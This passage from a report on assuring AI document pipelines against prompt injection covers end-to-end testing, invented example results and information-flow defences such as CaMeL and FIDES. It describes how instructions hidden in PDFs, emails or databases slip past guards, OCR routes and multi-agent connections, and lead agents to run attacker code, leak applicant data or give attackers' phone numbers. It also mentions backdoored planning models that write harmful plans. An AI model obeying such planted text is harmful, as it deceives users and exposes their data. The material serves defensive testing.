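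The direct test underestimated the success of end-to-end attacks for one goal and overestimated it for another. With GPT-4o-mini, the direct test made the agent run the attacker's code in 4% of runs, compared with 26% for the most successful end-to-end attack. It made the agent forward the hostile text to others in 83% of runs, compared with 64% for the most successful end-to-end attack. Each figure comes from only 50 runs on ten questions.

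The retriever returned the hostile email in nearly every run of those end-to-end attacks, so retrieval doesn't explain these differences. The attacks used the same instruction but added words to make the email more likely to be retrieved. Those words, or the other emails in the context, may have changed how the model responded. A frozen-context test should therefore use the exact text that the retriever would return, along with the passages that would surround it.

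The arrangement of the agents had a much larger effect. GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 2% to 4% of runs as a single agent and in up to 80% when several agents shared the work. Most of that increase also appeared in the direct test, where the rate rose from 2% to 58%, although the researchers had also adapted the hostile text to the new arrangement. They suggest that the agent running the code never saw the hostile email, so it didn't know where the code originated and trusted it because it came from another agent.

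These tests used no reranker, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one might weaken their attack. The tests also didn't combine word matching with embeddings, as some search systems do. Yin and colleagues used a reranker, but no tools or conversational memory. Conversational memory might store a hostile passage and return it in later conversations, which testing one question at a time wouldn't detect.

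Yin and colleagues' success rates also come from a single domain and a single model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable. Other models might resist better. Real shops also rank products by sales and customer ratings, which are harder to fake than a description. But none of the seven attacks was designed for the whole path, and Nie and colleagues' results suggest that an attack designed for it could do considerably better.

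The 79.9% survival rate also applies only to products already in the top ten before the attack. An attacker who edits a relevant product listing has that advantage, but one who uploads an unrelated document with a bare instruction faces conditions closer to those in Chang and colleagues' first test, in which the retriever never returned the hostile text.

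## Running an end-to-end evaluation and stating what it shows

Published survival rates come from other operators' pipelines, so operators who want a rate for their own pipeline have to run an end-to-end test. The test sends hostile inputs through every stage, but its result still depends on which attacker the testers assume.

### Setting up the test

The testers first write down the attacker's access and goal. In the email example, suppose the attacker can email the company and knows that an AI assistant answers questions about supplier contracts, but never sees its answers. The attacker wants the assistant to tell an employee to confirm the contract by calling a phone number, which in the test belongs to the testers. Writing this down also makes clear which attackers the results don't cover. Guo and Wei's attacker, for instance, controls some of the web pages that the system collects but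 doesn't know the model's internal numbers or its prompts.

Testers must submit hostile inputs where an attacker would, because a file copied straight into the index skips the gateway, the extractor and the guard. They should cover every entry point on the map, and the email test also needs a PDF that takes long enough to process to trigger the OCR service.

Each hostile input also needs a clean copy, with the instruction replaced by harmless text of the same length. If a stage drops both versions, it wasn't reacting to the instruction. If the guard blocks the clean copy, it has raised a false alarm. Guo and Wei made such a pair for every page in their benchmark to separate the effects of retrieval from the model's response to the instruction.

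The test system should have the same versions, thresholds, chunk sizes and time limits as the live one. Its index should be about as large, because a small index has fewer other chunks that could be retrieved instead of a hostile one. The test system has to be isolated from the live one, so that no employee gets an answer based on a test file. If the assistant can act, for example by sending email, a dummy program should record each action without carrying it out. The testers save the content after every stage, as they would for a stage record.

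Finally, they judge the attack's effect on the model by reading the context and the answer, because automatic scoring can miss a successful attack. Guo and Wei's automatic detector missed about one in nine of the answers in which the model had followed the attack's instruction. In 13 of 20 misses, the model had paraphrased the instruction over several sentences.

Automatic scoring can also count failed attacks as successes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) protected an agent design with security rules. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for AI agents, recorded 14 successful attacks on this design, but they inspected all 14 by hand and judged that none had succeeded. One source of error was that AgentDojo could count an attack as successful even when a rule had blocked the action.

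### Results for the email example

Suppose the testers send six hostile emails and a clean version of each, then ask the assistant 40 common questions about each contract. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Place of the instruction (invented results) | What happened at the guard | Contexts with any of its words | Contexts with the whole instruction | Answers that gave the phone number | Contexts with the clean twin's passage |
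|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | Read it and blocked the document | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Page 31 | Passed the document without reading that page | 14 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Page 1 of a slow scan | Never received the document | 11 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| PDF comment | Received the document without the comment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Page 2, across a chunk boundary | Read it and passed it | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Email body | Read it and passed it | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

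The slow scan took the OCR route past the guard, so a better guard would not have stopped it.

The guard missed the instruction on page 2, but the splitter cut it in two and no context contained both halves, so it arrived without its harmful effect. A search for the attacker's words would still have counted ten successful attacks. The instruction in the email body arrived whole, and the model ignored it in all six runs, but six runs are too few to show that the model would usually ignore it.

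The clean twins help explain the zeros. The page 1 twin entered 12 contexts, so the retriever would probably have picked the hostile version too if the guard had passed it. The extractor dropped the PDF comment from both versions, so that row reflects how it handles comments rather than hostile text.

Adding up the rows gives 16 successful attacks in 240 questions, or 6.7%, but that average depends on which six places the testers chose.

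### Removing stages one at a time

The saved content shows where an instruction disappeared, but not whether a later stage would have stopped it anyway. To find out, the testers remove one stage, resend the same inputs, then restore that stage and repeat the test with another.

Suppose that without the guard, the page 1 instruction enters 12 contexts and the assistant gives the phone number in 8 answers. No later stage makes up for the guard's absence on that document. The other five rows stay the same, so the guard protects against only one of the six documents. Without the reranker, the page 31 instruction enters 8 contexts instead of 14, so the reranker has been helping the attacker.

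Testers can't remove an extractor or a splitter, because later stages need its output, but they can replace it with a different version. For example, if they switch to overlapping chunks and the page 2 instruction then arrives whole, the company was safe only because a chunk boundary happened to split the instruction.

Removing stages one at a time can hide duplicated protection. If the guard and the reranker would each stop the same document, removing either one changes nothing and both look useless. Testers should therefore remove both together before anyone decides to drop one. Guo and Wei's test software allows this because it can run each defence alone or in combination with the others.

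The testers repeat the whole test after any change to a stage, because a new chunk size can alter what the retriever selects. They also need some new documents each time. If the security team has tuned its guard on the old ones, a better score may only reflect that tuning.

### Attackers who optimise for the whole path

A document written to get past the guard may rank poorly in retrieval, and one written to rank highly may trigger the guard. Testing only with documents like these will make the pipeline look safer than it is. Nie and colleagues' attack on all the stages, for example, did far better than the older attacks. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *STACK* that attacks not designed for layered safeguards can lead evaluators to overestimate how robust those safeguards are.

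Some of the testers should try to get documents through the whole pipeline, revising them after each failure. The report should state what feedback these testers received, whether they were still improving when they stopped, and how many attempts they made, since 20,000 failed attempts are much stronger evidence of security than 20.

Error messages can give real attackers useful feedback. Suppose each revised document has an independent 10% chance of passing each of three stages. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the error messages show which stage rejected the document, the attacker can work on one stage at a time, which takes about 30 attempts on average as long as fixing one stage doesn't undo the others.

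Operators can make it harder for attackers to learn which stage refused a file by sending outsiders the same message for every refusal and keeping the details in an internal log. Response time can also reveal the stage, so it should not vary by stage. Honest suppliers will then find it harder to learn why a file failed and may need a person to contact. Since these details can still leak by accident, some testers should attack with full knowledge of which stage refused.

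### Searching automatically for damaging data

A program can also look for failures that the testers didn't think of. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, which does this for tables of data, such as census records. It looks for the realistic data errors that would do the most damage to a model trained on the table.

SAVAGE searches for the columns that determine where errors occur, for example whether income is more often missing for people of a certain age and occupation. It also searches for the exact pattern, including the age range and the probability of an error. For each candidate, SAVAGE corrupts the training table, runs the entire pipeline from data cleaning to the trained model, and measures how well the model does on clean test data. It keeps the most damaging patterns and extends them with another column.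 It needs no access to the inner workings of any stage.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted values from census data and ran the result through an automatic cleaning tool. They then measured the trained model's AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC used for detectors. Guessing scores 0.5. With errors in 10% of the rows, the worst of 100 random corruptions left the AUC at 0.85, while SAVAGE's pattern cut it to 0.58. Random errors did no more damage even at 50%.

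Random errors fall across the whole table, so the model can still learn the true relationships from the remaining rows. SAVAGE concentrates its errors in one group and can hide a relationship completely. In a diabetes dataset, it removed values from records of people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. At an error budget of 30%, the model's F1 score fell to 0.36, compared with 0.87 for a pattern that earlier researchers designed by hand.

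An attack differs from both kinds of error because the attacker has a goal and usually wants to avoid detection. Zhu and colleagues point out that data poisoners try to make changes nobody will notice, whether or not the changes look like ordinary mistakes. SAVAGE instead estimates how bad errors could be with no attacker involved, within limits that the user considers realistic.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test language models, but an operator could apply their idea to documents. The program would vary page count, layout, file size and the position of a passage, then search for combinations that survive. It might well have found the problems with page 31 and the slow scan. Each attempt requires a full run of the pipeline. To save time, SAVAGE first searches with a faster cleaning method, then adjusts the best patterns for the slow one. Because it doesn't try every combination, finding nothing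 doesn't prove that no combination survives.

### Writing the result as an assurance case

Suppose the company makes the guard read whole documents and sends the OCR text through it. The testers then write 600 hostile documents, each from scratch, and none gets a complete instruction into the context. An assurance case based on this test could look like this.

| Part | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
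| Claim | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 200 hostile PDFs like those tested would put a complete instruction in the assistant's context for any of 40 common questions. |
| Scope | English PDFs of up to 60 pages that outsiders email to the company, under the configuration of 5 October 2026. Office files, shared folders and false statements without an instruction are outside it. |
| Evidence | 600 hostile documents with no survivors; 600 clean twins, of which the guard blocked 9; saved content from every stage; results with each stage removed or replaced. |
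| Reasons for doubt | Two testers who tailored their documents to the whole path got 3 of 50 through in ten days. The OCR supplier can change its service without notice. People checked only 100 of the contexts by hand. |
| Changes that void it | A new version of any stage or model; a different threshold, chunk size or time limit; a new entry point; permission for the assistant to use tools; an attack that got through in real use. |

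The figure of 1 in 200 comes from the 3/*n* rule for tests without a survivor.

Saying "Our pipeline blocks 99.5% of prompt injections" would overstate the result. This claim rests on the same 600 documents but leaves out the file type, the questions and the date. It also applies a bound for one set of documents to every attacker, including those who tailor their documents, although 6% of the tailored documents got through.

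The company should decide what to do about each reason for doubt. It can send weekly tracers through the OCR service and have people read more of the contexts. After a change on the last list, the company can't rely on the claim until the testers repeat the affected tests, although the change doesn't prove the claim false.

The three tailored documents are harder to deal with. The company can block those three, but two other testers might find three more.

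### Limiting what the model can do

Some researchers conclude that hostile text will eventually reach the model, so assurance should be based on what the model can do after reading it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes content inspection as an arms race in which every detector leads to a new evasion. Costa and colleagues argue that banks and hospitals need rules that always hold, since a filter only makes a successful attack less likely.

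This view has a lot in its favour when a model can take actions. Even if a company can't show that hostile contracts will never reach its assistant, it may be able to show that no contract can make the assistant email a stranger. Showing this doesn't require predicting what attackers will write.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) is the best-known design of this kind. It develops the two-model approach that nccdavid describes for product reviews. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

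A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. When a step requires reading outside content, the interpreter passes that content to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary. The interpreter stores that value without showing it to the privileged model.

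Each value carries labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or blocks the call.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant with email access to find a contract's notice period and send it to the legal department. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the contract, extract the notice period, and email the result. If page 31 of the contract contains an instruction to send the contract to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email. The instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the instruction. Researchers call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

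The attacker can still change the values used in the plan. If the employee had asked the assistant to email "the contact named in the contract", the attacker could have put another address in the contract. The policies exist for such cases and can block the assistant from sending a confidential document to an address that came from an untrusted file.

The labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique older than language models. It gives each piece of data a confidentiality label, which specifies who may read it, and an integrity label, which records how much the system trusts it. Anything a program computes from several values gets the strictest of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email counts as untrusted.

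FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the same idea to an agent that plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. When the plan depends on the content, as when the agent must check whether an email contains a meeting request, FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering yes or no. It can then show that answer to the planning model, because a single word leaves almost no room for an instruction.

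These guarantees depend on the labels being correct and on every route to an action going through the check. FIDES also treats the user's message, the models and the tool descriptions as trusted, so the guarantees depend on those too.

### What the limits cost

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, but with the rules on, none succeeded against either agent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

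| Agent (Costa and colleagues) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules made the basic agent nearly useless on Slack tasks, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. These results are for GPT-4o, now an old model. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so some of the lost performance came from the model's difficulty in handling variables. The rest came from the rules themselves, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid.

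Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.2. It completed 67% of the tasks without policies and 37.5% with policies. Both figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times, but completion also dropped to 37.5% with a second model. With policies on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

The same researchers report a better balance for their own agent, Randori. With its rules always on, it completed 75% of the tasks using GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. This is partly because Randori's plan can approve the use of certain untrusted data in advance. In both successful attacks, the user had asked Randori to make a payment as described in a file, which the attacker had changed. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of the whole approach, because the labels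 can't show that the file's contents are suspicious.

They also sorted AgentDojo's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack by difficulty. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include, so separating the two models should normally stop it without any policy. A high overall score on this benchmark therefore mostly reflects the easier cases.

### Where the guarantees fail

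A guarantee for one agent may not hold when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, so an attacker's text in the database could add a step that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

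On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. However, the researchers had already shown that an attack designed for the connection between agents could work. Their fix, which sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, reduced the rate to 0.0% but also lowered the number of tasks completed, though less so for the strongest models. An assurance case for a single CaMeL agent should therefore list "connection to another agent" among the changes that void it.

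Label tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a changed value only on the branch of the plan that actually runs. If a secret decides whether a value changes, an unchanged value can reveal the secret without carrying a label. CaMeL also retries failed plans in ordinary code that has no tracking, so repeated attempts can leak a secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues' own system has a machine-checked proof about how information flows through it, which CaMeL lacks, but the proof doesn't show that the sources are labelled correctly.

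Nikolaou and colleagues instead criticize CaMeL for checking policies one tool call at a time. These policies can't naturally express a rule about a whole task, such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". A long task may also fail at its last step, after the operator has paid for all the others. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the complete plan before any tool runs.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to limit, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan with branches for everything the screen might show. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps, but could influence which of the planned steps the agent took. For example, an advertisement that looked like a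 cookie notice could get the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan already included closing cookie notices.

### Misleading answers and poisoned models

Limits on actions do little to protect the assistant in the email example, because it only answers questions. The attack succeeds if the attacker's phone number appears in an answer, which requires no tool call. Under CaMeL, the quarantined model would still read page 31 and could return the attacker's number. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, an early critique from the company SentinelAI, Tallam and Miller (2025) object that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output, so a summary could pass a hidden instruction on to a person.

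Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter rule could ban untrusted text from the message, but then the agent could no longer send summaries of outside email. To assess harm through answers, the operator still has to measure what untrusted text arrives and how it changes the answer.

Poisoned training data undermines these designs' assumption that the planning model is trustworthy. If that model has a backdoor, the user's own request can contain the trigger, such as the file paths that Hu and colleagues used. The model would then write a harmful plan without reading any untrusted content, and the labels would show nothing wrong. A policy could still block some of the actions, such as a payment above a fixed limit, but not a harmful action that looks like an ordinary one.
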